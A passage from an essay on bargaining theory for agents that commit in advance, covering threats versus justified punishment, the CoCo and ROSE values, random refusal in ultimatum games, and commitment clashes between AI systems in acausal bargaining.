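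Trying to commit to 50 or less is pointless, because waiting does at least as well and avoids the small loss from trying. Anyone who tries to commit will therefore demand more than 50, so two successful commitments will always clash. A larger demand is then no more likely to cause a clash than a smaller one, so each negotiator might as well demand all 100. If the other side is doing this too, the average payoffs are as follows, ignoring the small loss from trying.

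| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Payoff from also trying | Payoff from waiting | Chance of a clash if both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 25 per cent |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5 | 81 per cent |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98 per cent |

Trying is better than waiting in every row, and also when the other side waits. Both sides therefore try, although both would prefer that neither did. The more reliable their commitments are, the more likely they are to clash. One side can do better by waiting only when success is completely certain, because trying against someone who is sure to take everything would use up resources and gain nothing.

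If Kokotajlo is right that software can bind itself easily, artificial agents would be near the bottom of the table. But the negotiators in this example face a Prisoner's Dilemma, which agents can escape if they can read each other's policies. Each could commit to holding back if and only if the other does. They would then get 50 each, provided both accept that they should split evenly if neither commits. This doesn't work for agents that bind themselves before reading each other.

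Time can also end a deadlock. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random. The negotiators start with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly. This result is of little help to agents in a single acausal encounter. If a policy would lapse after some time, the other agent's model of it would have to include the lapse, so the policy would be weaker from the start.

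People seem to do better than several of these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. A proposer offered a division, and a responder accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit beforehand to a minimum, theory predicted that they would demand 10 euros, but they mostly asked for about half. When both could commit at the same time, both sides' commitments clustered around an even split. In late rounds, pairs in either version lost almost no money, while pairs who couldn't commit beforehand still lost a good deal through rejected offers.

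These participants had an obvious division to settle on, and they all shared the human habit of regarding it as fair. Agents in the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky example have two plausible divisions, and if their origins are very different, they might not share a habit of regarding either one as fair. The experiment suggests that commitments needn't be dangerous when everyone has the same idea of a fair demand, but that is the condition most in doubt in acausal bargaining.

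### When agents misread each other's demands

Even agents that agree about the rules and know each other's preferences may sometimes have to clash. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2023) studies a claimant who takes some share of a pie and a responder who sees only a blurred signal of how much. The responder accepts or rejects the claim, and rejecting it leaves both with nothing. The claimant can also take more than the whole pie, in which case accepting would leave the responder worse off than rejecting. A real example might be a country that gradually builds installations on a disputed island while its rival tries to judge how far it has gone.

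If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the whole pie, so the responder has to reject any claim that looks too large. Because the signal is blurred, it sometimes rejects a claim that was within the limit. In the best equilibrium, the claimant takes exactly the whole pie and the responder knows this, but still rejects the claim whenever the signal is above a certain cutoff. Rejecting loses it nothing, because accepting would also have given it nothing.

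The risk of disagreement depends heavily on how blurred the signal is. When the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation as large as the whole pie, the two sides agree only 38 per cent of the time. Wolitzky's formula gives about 95 per cent when the standard deviation is a tenth of the pie, and the risk disappears as the signal becomes perfect. The claimant can't solve the problem by announcing that its claim is small, because it would also say that if the claim were large.

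This result applies well to agents that model each other imperfectly, since a model of another agent's demand is a noisy signal of it. Such agents therefore have a reason to punish even without mistaken beliefs about preferences. If the punished agent has a policy of retaliating, an occasional rejection needed to limit demands could start the chain of reprisals in the pie example.

Repeating the game helps only in some circumstances. If both sides see the signal, the responder can set a limit that the claimant has reason to respect, and can end up with a share. If only the responder sees it, a large class of policies can't deter the claimant from taking everything, although patient players can make rejections rare. If a rejection starts a permanent conflict, the probability that the two sides are in conflict approaches 1 over time. One agent's estimate of another is normally private, unless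 the other agent can model that estimate.

Clashes of this sort would be rarer if both sides had better models of each other, which supports the optimists. But Wolitzky finds that when two sides take turns making demands, each does better when its own demands are clear to the other and the other's demands are less clear to it. An agent may therefore prefer to keep its model of the other imprecise.

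## Can a threat be told apart from a justified punishment?

A popular policy is to ignore threats but still punish wrongdoing. If everyone followed it and agreed about which acts were threats, making threats would gain nothing and punishments would still deter. But the two sides can disagree about whether an act is a threat or a justified deterrent.

Suppose an upstream farmer can divert a river, which gains him 5 and loses a downstream farmer 10. The downstream farmer could vow to break the dam if this happens, which would lose each of them a further 20. Both farmers follow the same policy of ignoring threats and punishing wrongdoing. If both believe that the river is shared, the vow is a fair deterrent and the upstream farmer doesn't divert the river. If both believe that the upstream farmer may do as he likes, the downstream farmer makes no vow, and the payoffs are (5, -10). But each may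 hold the view that suits him. The upstream farmer then ignores the vow as a threat, the downstream farmer breaks the dam as a just punishment, and the payoffs are (-15, -30). The upstream farmer sees the breaking of the dam as wrongdoing, so he now has grounds to punish the downstream farmer.

The definition of a threat used so far covers the downstream farmer's vow, because breaking the dam would harm both sides. It also covers most other deterrents that would harm whoever carries them out, so an agent that wants to ignore some threats and respect others needs a further test.

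Payoffs alone can't show whether an offer is a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over a trade. In the earlier example, Alice demands money from Bob and has a button that would destroy his savings. Suppose instead that Bob's $10,000 herd is sick, and Alice wants $1,000 for a medicine that she would have to pay $500 to dispose of if it went unsold. In both cases, a deal moves $1,000 from Bob to Alice, and without a deal she loses $500 and he loses $10,000. The difference is that if Bob had never met Alice, he would have kept his money in the first case and lost his herd in the second.

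### Worse than what?

The most obvious test is whether an agent threatens to leave the other worse off than some default. The simplest default is that the agent does nothing. By this test, Alice's button is a threat and her medicine is an offer.

The test gives odd results when people owe each other something. A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant for unpaid rent would leave the tenant worse off than by doing nothing, but few people would call this extortion. Many people would call it extortion if a passer-by demanded $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, even though the offer is better for the child than doing nothing. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public, because each takes what it thinks the other side owes as the default.

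Adjusting the default so that tenants pay and passers-by help would make it depend on a view about what people owe each other, which is what the two farmers disagreed about.

### Would the agent do it anyway?

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default should instead be what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. This presumably excludes any gain from influencing the other side, since blackmail can maximise utility too. The test is then whether the agent would do the harm even if it couldn't influence anyone. A passer-by who demands payment to save the child is making a threat if they would otherwise have saved the child for free, but selling a service if they would otherwise have walked on.

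This test counts too many actions as threats. In another story about the baron and the countess, he spends 19.98 silver pieces on a winged sandal that only she wants, and commits himself to accepting no less than 20. Turning down 19.99 would lose him money, so the commitment makes sense only as a way to influence her. By this test he is making a threat, and so is any shop that refuses a profitable offer because it wants a higher price. The test also makes the landlord's case depend on the housing market. He is making a threat if the flat would stand empty, but not if he could easily find a new tenant, because then he would evict the old one anyway.

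The test also misses some cases. Suppose a politician's rival obtains evidence of a crime and will publish it unless the politician withdraws from the election. Publishing would help the rival win, so he would do it even if he couldn't influence the politician's decision. His demand passes the test, although it looks very much like blackmail. An arsonist's threat to burn cars also passes if he enjoys burning them.

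An agent could even change its preferences so that it enjoyed doing harm, which would turn its threats into offers. Others could refuse to count preferences adopted for this purpose, but they would have to work out where the preferences came from. The disguised rocks discussed earlier raise the same difficulty.

### A breach of a fair division

The remaining test compares what an agent gets with its fair share. Under this test, forcing an agent below its fair share is wrong, and a punishment that protects that share is justified. This gives sensible answers in the landlord and pond cases, provided the rent is fair.

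*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* develops the idea by treating unfair harm as a debt. Suppose someone can gain $100,000 by an act that costs another person $20,000. The post bases the debt on what the other person would have agreed to, and suggests repaying the $20,000 and splitting the remaining $80,000. But a reader pointed out that the $100,000 might come from serving customers better, and the $20,000 might be what a competitor lost when its customers left. Few people think the better business owes the competitor anything. The author agreed that some losses should create no debt, just as Bob owes Alice nothing if she dislikes his haircut. So the test needs a list of who is entitled to what, as well as a formula for dividing gains. Agents may not share that formula, as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky example showed.

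Fairness also depends on where the bargaining starts. A highwayman who can burn a merchant's silk might propose an even split, since neither will have any silk without an agreement. Taken alone, this encounter is the same game as dividing a windfall. But a merchant who accepts such a split from five highwaymen in a row reaches the market with about 3 per cent of the silk.

| Case | Worse than doing nothing | Harm done only to influence | Breach of a fair division |
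|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord will evict a tenant who doesn't pay, though the flat would stand empty | Threat | Threat | Not a threat, if the rent is fair |
| A passer-by who would have saved a child for nothing asks for $1,000 | Not a threat | Threat | Threat |
| A seller refuses a profitable price | Not a threat | Threat | Depends on the fair price |
| A rival will publish a secret unless a politician withdraws | Threat | Not a threat | Depends on who is entitled to the secret |

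Even a crude test for telling threats from justified punishments would prevent clashes if both sides used it, whether or not it matched human intuitions. But each farmer, landlord or seller can find a respectable test that favours their own side.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a more practical explanation of why people condemn extortion and accept proportionate retaliation. Most agents are worse off in a world with extortion, while retaliation may benefit them by making others cooperate. An updateless agent might accept this standard if it started out equally likely to be the baron or the countess. When 5 per cent of countesses refuse and don't retaliate, blackmail leaves the pair 10 units worse off per encounter on average, so such an agent would expect to lose 5. It would do better if everyone gave up blackmail, but this gives it a reason to do so only if its own choice is strongly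 linked to the choices of others. An agent that has always expected to be the baron has no such reason.

### Yudkowsky's rule against searching for harm

Another approach is to judge the reasoning behind a punishment. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* quotes a rule from Yudkowsky's fiction, by which anyone "calculating how to pessimize a utility function", meaning how to make another agent's payoff as low as possible, is making a mistake. The rule also forbids thinking about how much something will hurt someone, except to avoid hurting them. The post recommends looking for ways to repair the harm and prevent it from happening again, such as making the offender pay for the repairs. Agents in an acausal bargain model each other's reasoning, so they might be able to check that the other side follows the rule.

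Repairs don't always deter. A reader gave the example of a thief who takes $100 each time and is caught one time in ten. Returning the money when caught still leaves the thief an average profit of $90 per theft. Removing the profit takes a penalty of $1,000, and someone has to choose that figure for its effect on thieves. Another reader replied that a search for ways to prevent theft may end in punishment if nothing else works. That seems reasonable, but considering other options first doesn't make the punishment any better for the thief.

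A more basic objection is that Yudkowsky also endorses commitments to deter. A robber might commit to blowing up a bank unless it pays him, and the bank's owner might commit to blowing it up if anyone robs it. Most people would say the owner is in the right, but decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any goals, including robbers. Both must also consider how much the other would mind an explosion, so the rule seems to apply to both or neither.

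### Putting a price on threats

Agents that can't agree about which acts are threats might still agree on a way of dividing gains that makes threats unprofitable. The classic solution, from Nash's (1953) *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, does nearly the opposite. It extends his earlier bargaining theory to games where players can threaten each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the method as having two stages. Each player first declares what it will do if negotiations fail, and the two declarations together set the disagreement point. The players then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point.

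The result is simple if the players can pay each other. Let s be the largest total payoff they can achieve together. Let v be the lead that player 1 can secure over player 2 when each cares only about the difference between their payoffs. Player 1 then gets (s + v)/2 and player 2 gets (s - v)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman give this example:

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2, 1) | (-1, -2) |
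| Bottom | (-2, -1) | (1, 2) |

Player 1 chooses the row, and by choosing the top one finishes one unit ahead whatever player 2 does, even though the game looks symmetrical and neither player can guarantee more than 0. If s = 3 and v = 1, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split such games into a cooperative part, in which the players share a goal, and a competitive part, in which one gains what the other loses. They independently reached the same formula and called the result the coco value (often written CoCo). They also showed that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide for two players who can pay each other.

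Suppose two agents have nothing to divide, but the first can destroy d units of the second's payoff at no cost to itself. Then s is 0 and v is d, so the second agent pays the first d/2 to do nothing. If the first can destroy d1 of the second's payoff and the second can destroy d2 of the first's, the first receives (d1 - d2)/2, or pays if this is negative.

A threat that also hurts the threatener is worth less. If carrying it out would make the target lose d and the threatener lose a smaller amount c, the payment is (d - c)/2. The baron gets nothing for his secret, because revealing it would harm him as much as it would harm the countess. She could claim 15 for keeping quiet about his debts, because if she exposed them he would lose 50 and she would lose only 20.

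Kohlberg and Neyman extend the method to larger groups. If a large number of producers need a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth a quarter of their total output. If blocking the producers would cost the regulator half of the output lost, the position is worth only about 6 per cent of total output. They present these figures as a measure of the temptation to use the power of approval to extract payments.

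### The race to build threats

Agents that divide things this way have a reason to increase the harm they can do to each other. Suppose each can build the capacity to destroy up to M units of the other's payoff, giving up k units of its own payoff for each unit of capacity. If one builds x and the other builds y, the first ends up with (x - y)/2 - kx. Each unit it builds adds 1/2 - k to its payoff, whatever the other has built, so if k is below 1/2, both build M. Their threats then cancel out, and each ends up with kM less than if neither had built anything.

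With M at 100 and k at 0.2, the payoffs are:

| Payoffs (A, B) | B builds nothing | B builds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A builds nothing | (0, 0) | (-50, 30) |
| A builds 100 | (30, -50) | (-20, -20) |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both sides lose 20 units even though nobody ever carries out a threat.

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, found a similar effect in a richer model. Two sides divide their labour between making weapons and producing goods, and then share disputed land. Both would rather share the land than fight, but each side's weapons determine how well it would do in a fight. They compare three rules for dividing the land. One gives both sides the same gain over fighting, another is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the third has each side give up the same amount from the best deal it could have hoped for.

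Identical sides each get half of the land under any of these rules. But they arm most, and so end up poorest, under the first rule, which depends most directly on how well each would do in a fight. They arm least and end up richest under the third. If the sides are very different, there may be no rule that both prefer. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a follow-up, adds that when the sides have a lot to gain from trade, at least one of these rules can support complete disarmament, while the Nash solution always leads to some arming.

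Norms against threats can therefore have practical value even among agents willing to make them. In the simpler model, if the payment were a tenth of the difference in capacity instead of half, building capacity would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.1 per unit.

### Diffractor's ROSE value

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Diffractor (2022) argued that threats work under the CoCo value because it assumes that gaining options should never make an agent worse off. In a game of Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will. A driver who gains the option of swerving could be worse off, because the opponent can then demand that the driver swerve instead.

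The post suggested that agents fall back on a pair of actions that are each a best response to the other, so that neither chooses its fallback merely to frighten the other side. But games often have many such pairs, and the agents may disagree about which to use. A reader also objected that an updateless agent can sincerely adopt a harsh fallback, because it judges its policy as a whole.

Diffractor's next proposal, also from 2022, was the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It resists threats in a specific sense. Suppose every agent receives buttons that destroy other agents' payoffs without reducing its own, and can press them whatever else it does. Each agent still gets what it would have gotten without the buttons, however powerful they are.

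The idea is easiest to see when Bob chooses what happens and Alice can only pay him. Suppose he has three options:

| Bob's option | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| His favourite | 40 | 0 |
| The most productive | 20 | 70 |
| The cruel one | 30 | -100 |

The ROSE value has Alice pay Bob just enough to make the most productive option as good for him as his favourite. She pays 20, so Bob gets 40 and she gets 50. The cruel option doesn't change these payoffs. Under the CoCo value, adding the cruel option would raise Bob's payoff from 65 to 110 and lower Alice's from 25 to -20.

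Diffractor proved that this is the only solution for such games that resists threats and meets four other conditions. Each agent gets at least what it can guarantee, nothing goes to waste, duplicate options don't matter, and Bob never loses by having more options. The proof works as follows in this example:

1. Suppose Bob can choose only the most productive option or a settlement of 40 for him and 50 for Alice. He can guarantee himself 40, she can't get less than 50, and there are 90 to share, so they must get 40 and 50.
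2. Give Bob buttons that destroy payoffs, including his own. By threat resistance, nothing changes.
3. Add his favourite and the cruel option. Each is the same as the settlement with some payoffs destroyed, so they are duplicates and again nothing changes.
4. Remove the settlement and the buttons. Bob can't gain by losing options, but his favourite still guarantees him 40. He therefore gets 40, and Alice gets the other 50.

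When both agents can act, the ROSE value averages over the two possible orders. The agent that goes first assumes the other will respond in whatever way suits itself best, and offers it just enough to do something more useful. The second agent then proposes the most productive arrangement overall and keeps whatever this adds. Averaging treats the agents equally without deciding who commits first. Diffractor had no equally satisfying proof that this is the only solution for the general case.

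### What threat resistance gives up

In the one-sided case, Alice keeps the whole gain from cooperation. A reader gave the example of Bob, a baker who has already baked some bread and can only give it to Alice or throw it away. She then owes him about a cent. He can recover the cost of his ingredients only if he reaches an agreement with her before he bakes. More generally, no agent gets more than the best payoff it could have had without being paid, however much it does for others.

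The ROSE value also resists only unconditional threats. A button that lowers all of Bob's payoffs equally gives Alice no extra leverage, because it doesn't change which option he prefers or how much she must offer to change his mind. But if Alice invents an action that ruins every response of Bob's except the one that suits her, she can claim more. As a consolation, Diffractor says the extra amount depends on what the threatener would gain by using the new action, not on how much it would hurt the other side. If both sides become very good at such threats, the result approaches a coin toss over who gets everything they want. Diffractor later mentioned a different solution that provably avoids the problem, but said it still needed a lot of work.

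When agents can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the agents may disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggested that they bargain over the choice in rounds, with each round guaranteeing everyone a better fallback than the last, so that less and less remains in dispute. A reader replied that one stubborn agent could still threaten everything over the small amount still in dispute. Diffractor hadn't proved that the procedure works.

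The ROSE value doesn't help either unless both sides adopt it. If Bob has the cruel option and demands his CoCo share of 110, while Alice demands her ROSE share of 50, their demands exceed the 90 units available by 70.

Retaliation against a punisher is a conditional threat, so the ROSE value's guarantee doesn't cover it. It isn't obvious that a solution should resist all such threats. One reader pointed out that a homeowner who is prepared to defend some gold makes stealing it worse for a thief without changing the thief's other options. This defence has the same form as the action Alice invented, so a solution that gave no weight to conditional threats would give it no weight either.

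## Can a punishment deter without escalating?

Each farmer thinks he is in the right, so a punishment meant for a wrongdoer may fall on someone who sincerely disagrees about what is fair. Yudkowsky proposes that an agent punish only enough to make an unfair demand slightly unprofitable for whoever makes it. To work out how much punishment that takes, the agent needs a view about each side's fair share, but it doesn't need to decide whether the other side's policy counts as a threat.

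### Bargains that are worse for both

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts with two programs, A and B, that can read each other and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they always cooperate, they get 12 each, and if they always defect, they get 8 each. Suppose B will cooperate in three rounds if A cooperates in all four, which would give A 9 and B 14. A would get more by accepting than the 8 it gets from mutual defection, but then any program that could read A would offer it the same deal, so A should refuse.

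Now suppose B sincerely believes that 11 for A and 13 for B is fair. A still shouldn't accept, because that would reward B for having a skewed idea of fairness. But A can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for B, which is better for both than 8 each. B gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with A, so its idea of fairness has gained it nothing. B can accept for the same reason, since A gets less than the 11 that B thinks is fair.

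More generally, each agent draws up a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair and gets worse for both sides. Suppose one agent's list runs (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98) and so on, and the other's runs (90, 110), (89, 108), (88, 106) and so on, with the first agent's payoff first in each pair. The two lists meet at (80, 90). Each agent ends up 10 units worse off than if it had accepted the other's idea of fairness, but both avoid a complete breakdown. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

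In the comments, Armstrong proposed that each agent should leave the other what it thinks the other deserves. This would give (90, 100) in the example above, which is better for both. But an agent could then claim more than it thought fair without losing anything, and doing so would reduce the other's payoff. A reader pointed out that even a slightly spiteful agent would therefore claim as much as possible. Yudkowsky worried that a few agents who gave in to excessive claims would be enough to tempt everyone else into making them, and that two agents making such claims would destroy a great deal when they met. A small penalty for overclaiming removes the temptation, as long as few agents give in.

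### Refusing at random

Some bargains can't be made slightly worse, because an agent can only accept or reject them. In *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a proposer and a responder have $10 to divide. A responder who accepts everything will get very low offers, but one who refuses anything below $5 will get nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair.

Yudkowsky suggests accepting unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If the responder is offered $4, the proposer would keep $6, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. For an offer of $1, which would leave the proposer $9, the probability is just under 5/9. One formula that does this is (5/x)^1.01, where x is the number of dollars the proposer would keep.

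| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100 per cent | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83 per cent | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71 per cent | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62 per cent | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55 per cent | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The proposer does best by offering $5 but loses only a few cents on average by offering less. The responder still gets something from an unfair offer, whereas a flat refusal would give it nothing.

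Because the penalty is small, this policy is sensitive to pushovers. If even one responder in a hundred accepts anything, a proposer who can't tell responders apart does better by offering $4 than $5. The other responders can correct this by refusing $4 offers slightly more often. When one in ten accepts anything, the others need to lower their acceptance of $4 offers only from 83 to about 81 per cent. But if more than five in six accept anything, the proposer does better by offering $4 even if the rest always refuse it.

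People refuse low offers more often than the formula recommends. In experiments Yudkowsky cites, they accepted $4 offers 79 per cent of the time and $3 offers only 45 per cent, so proposers averaged $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3. Yudkowsky suggests that refusing this often may be a reasonable response to a population that includes some pushovers.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's trial of the idea at work. The author told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100 per cent for the top rating, 90 per cent for an average one and 50 per cent for a place on an improvement plan. The rating was average, so the author rolled a ten-sided die, and the result was to stay. The boss didn't watch the roll and had to take the author's word for it. In an acausal bargain nobody can watch the roll either, but a good model of an agent's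 policy would include the probabilities.

### Yielding to a driver who never swerves

In 2024 Mikhail Samin, another writer on LessWrong, applied the same method to threats. Samin's example is a game of Chicken. If one driver goes straight and the other yields, the first gets 5 and the second gets -1. If they crash, each gets -100. Tossing a coin to decide who yields would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair value.

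Suppose one driver has committed never to swerve, and the other yields with probability p. The stubborn driver averages 5p - 100(1 - p), which is less than the 2 from agreeing to the coin toss if p is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If the other driver yields 97 per cent of the time, the stubborn driver averages 1.85 and the other driver averages about -4. Against an opponent who has already committed, the other driver would get -100 by never yielding and -1 by always yielding, but always yielding would encourage everyone else to stop swerving.

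The countess could use this method too. The baron's threat stops being profitable when more than 9.1 per cent of countesses refuse. If each countess refuses one threat in ten at random, they share the burden of deterring him instead of leaving it to the few who always refuse. A baron who foresees this expects to lose 1 unit by threatening. If he threatens anyway, she loses 19 on average, compared with 10 if she always paid and 100 if she always refused.

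The method carries only a small expected loss in these examples because the threatener also loses a lot when the threat fails. If a crash harmed the stubborn driver less, the other driver would have to refuse more often to make stubbornness unprofitable. The table keeps the other driver's loss from a crash at 100.

| Stubborn driver's loss in a crash | Highest safe chance of yielding | Other driver's average payoff |
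|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 per cent | -3.8 |
| 10 | 80 per cent | -20.8 |
| 1 | 50 per cent | -50.5 |
| 0 | 40 per cent | -60.4 |

An agent that can do great harm while losing little itself is therefore still dangerous to anyone using this method, unless it foresees that they would refuse and so makes no threat.

### When both sides are sincere

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and each honestly thinks its fair share is 55. One proposes to keep 55 and leave 45. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only 45, so it accepts with a probability just under 45/55, or about 82 per cent. On average, the proposer gets about 45 and the responder about 37, so together they lose about 18 per cent of the total. The loss would be about 4 per cent if each thought it deserved 51, and about 57 per cent if each thought it deserved 70. If the responder always refused, they would lose everything in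 all three cases.

The proposer could also have given way by offering 55 and keeping 45 for certain. It averages almost exactly the same by insisting, so it has little reason to reconsider, even though insisting reduces the responder's average from 55 to 37.

In the novel where Yudkowsky explains the method, children who play the game repeatedly learn to agree about what is fair, and refusals become rarer. One of Samin's readers worried that an agent that changes its idea of fairness whenever others refuse its offers might become exploitable again. Samin replied that agents with nothing in common probably shouldn't adjust their ideas of fairness, and certainly not towards an uneven split. But then two agents that each think they deserve 55 would keep losing 18 per cent each time they met.

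An agent can also use random refusal to enforce a greedy demand. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder should settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. That rule fails because the proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds, which the responder accepts only 44 per cent of the time, for an average of less than $3. But a responder could declare that its fair share is $9 and use Yudkowsky's formula to enforce it. A proposer who adapted to this demand would offer $9. One who used the same method in return would offer $9 only about 55 per cent of the time, and a much smaller amount the rest of the time, to keep the responder's average below $5. The method makes greedy demands unprofitable against opponents who also use it, but it doesn't determine which demands are greedy.

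### Punishing the demand instead of the damage

Random refusal doesn't escalate by itself, because its probability depends on what the other side asked for, not on how much either side has lost. The same principle can be applied to the pie example, where each side responds to its own losses by destroying some of the other's pie. The comparison below is derived from that model and does not come from a published source.

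Suppose both sides agree that 50 is fair. Each leaves the other 50 minus the amount by which the other's demand exceeds 50. Two demands of 51 then leave 49 each, and two demands of 70 leave 30 each. Neither side reacts to its loss, so the punishment stops there.

Under this rule, a side loses one unit for each extra unit it demands. Retaliation at a rate of one half has the same marginal effect, so the two rules deter greed equally well, but retaliation is much more destructive when both sides demand too much.

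| Both sides demand | Each gets if they punish the demand | Each gets if they retaliate for damage at a rate of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 47 |
| 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 |

One side can end the chain of retaliation by punishing only demands, not punishments. Suppose such a side meets a harsher one that destroys three units for every unit it falls short of its demand, and both demand 51. The harsh side gets 49, two units short, so it destroys six units and leaves the other with 43. The harsh side then loses nothing more, so it has no reason to punish again. When the harsh side instead met an opponent that retaliated at a rate of one half, the opponent ended up with nothing.

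A side must be able to read a demand to punish it. If each side overestimates the other's demand by one unit, each unfairly loses one unit. This is no better than retaliation at a rate of one half, where each side also loses one unit if both imagine they have lost one. Some policies also have no single demand to read. A program might demand 50 from opponents that punish greed and 70 from everyone else, and a punisher that looked only at what the program demanded of it would find nothing wrong.

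The two sides also need a shared reference point. Suppose each thinks its own fair share is 55 and the other's is 45. Each then sees the other's demand as 10 units too high, blames the other for the whole overlap, and leaves it only 35, the same amount that retaliation at a rate of one half would leave. If both used 50 as the reference point, each would accept that it caused half of the 10-unit overlap and punish the other only for the rest.

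Yudkowsky's lists have the same weakness. In the list (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), the other side loses one unit for every two the list's owner gives up. This is the half-unit rule from the pie example in another form, and it gives the same result when both sides use such lists. If the other side lost nearly as much as the owner at each step, two lists that started only slightly apart might not meet until both sides had lost almost everything. The lists therefore prevent a serious clash only if the steps are lenient or the agents nearly agree about fairness.

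### Second offers

A proposer can exploit random refusal if it can try again. Suppose a responder judges each offer separately, and the proposer tries to keep $9, then $8, and so on down to $5. The responder eventually accepts one of these offers, and the proposer averages about $8.33.

The responder might accept nothing below $5 after its first refusal. This helps, but the proposer can still open by trying to keep $9 and offer an even split if refused, which earns it about $7.22 on average. Samin's solution is to reject every opening offer, bargain until the other side won't improve its terms, and randomise only when responding to the final offer. This requires the responder to be able to recognise a final offer.

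A proposer may also have a good reason to come back with a better offer. It might have tried its best alternative and found it disappointing, or learned that the goods were worth more than it had thought. Both sides may miss a worthwhile trade if the responder refuses to reopen talks, but a proposer can pretend to have such a reason if the responder is willing. The reader who raised this problem knew of no strategy that solved it, and Samin's advice doesn't fully answer it.

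A proposer who can try other responders can get around a refusal without making anyone a second offer. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buyer of paperclips who demands an unfairly low price. A seller might agree to that price but supply only half as many paperclips, so that the buyer gains less overall than from a fair deal. This doesn't punish the buyer if they can get the other half from another seller on the same terms, so the penalty has to take account of the buyer's alternatives.

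In a single acausal encounter, each agent has one policy and no later round in which to improve an offer. But before committing, an agent might test several policies against its model of the other. If it could also predict the result of the other's random choice, rather than just the probability, it could pick the greediest demand that the other would happen to accept.

### Opponents that look like rocks

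Samin recommends using the same probabilities against a rock as against any other opponent. A reader objected that a driver should always swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. Samin replied that the advice was about players with known payoffs, and that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody set rolling to exploit it.

Yudkowsky had made the same distinction. If somebody designed a robot to reject every offer below $9, a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time. But nobody should turn down a harvest because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain. An agent must therefore still judge where a rock came from, and it may judge wrongly.

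Random refusal makes such mistakes much less harmful. In the earlier example, a rock offered an agent 20 units out of 100, and always refusing was worthwhile only if there would otherwise be more than two disguised rocks for every three innocent ones. If the agent instead accepts about 62.5 per cent of the time, it loses only 7.5 units on average to each innocent rock and still gains 30 for each disguised rock it deters. Random refusal is therefore worthwhile if there would otherwise be more than one disguised rock for every four innocent ones.

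The improvement is even larger in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, where flat refusal made sense only if disguised rocks would otherwise outnumber innocent ones by more than 33 to one. An agent that refuses at random needs to refuse only about 1.9 per cent of the time, so its average loss to each innocent rock falls from 100 units to 1.9. The policy is then justified if there would otherwise be slightly fewer than two disguised rocks for every three innocent ones.

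An agent can calculate these probabilities only if it knows what the threatener would gain and lose. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright, which brings back the full loss whenever the threat is real.

### An opponent that expected a different policy

In April 2026, DiGiovanni published a research agenda that described bargaining between AI systems as a serious risk, partly because the systems might disagree about what is fair. Samin commented that capable agents would solve this problem with the method above. An agent that understood the method would see that threats were unprofitable, so being able to commit first wouldn't matter.

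DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that threatening such an agent is a mistake ex post, for someone who knows its policy. The threatener may have committed ex ante, when it expected the agent to have a different policy. In Samin's example, suppose a driver believes that some opponents always yield and the rest yield 97 per cent of the time. If the driver thinks that more than about one opponent in twenty always yields, never swerving is worth more than the fair value of 2. A driver who overestimates that share can therefore reasonably commit to never swerving and then meet someone who uses Samin's method.

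When that happens, the method still limits the damage, provided a crash would badly harm the stubborn side. It can't help if neither driver uses it.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, explains why an agent like the stubborn driver might choose not to find out the other's policy before committing. Suppose Bob can look at Alice's program before he commits to his own. Alice's program might demand more if he looks, because looking suggests that he intends to adapt to what he finds. Bob has a similar problem if his program lowers its demands whenever they clash with hers, since she then has a reason to demand more from such programs. He may therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a clash.

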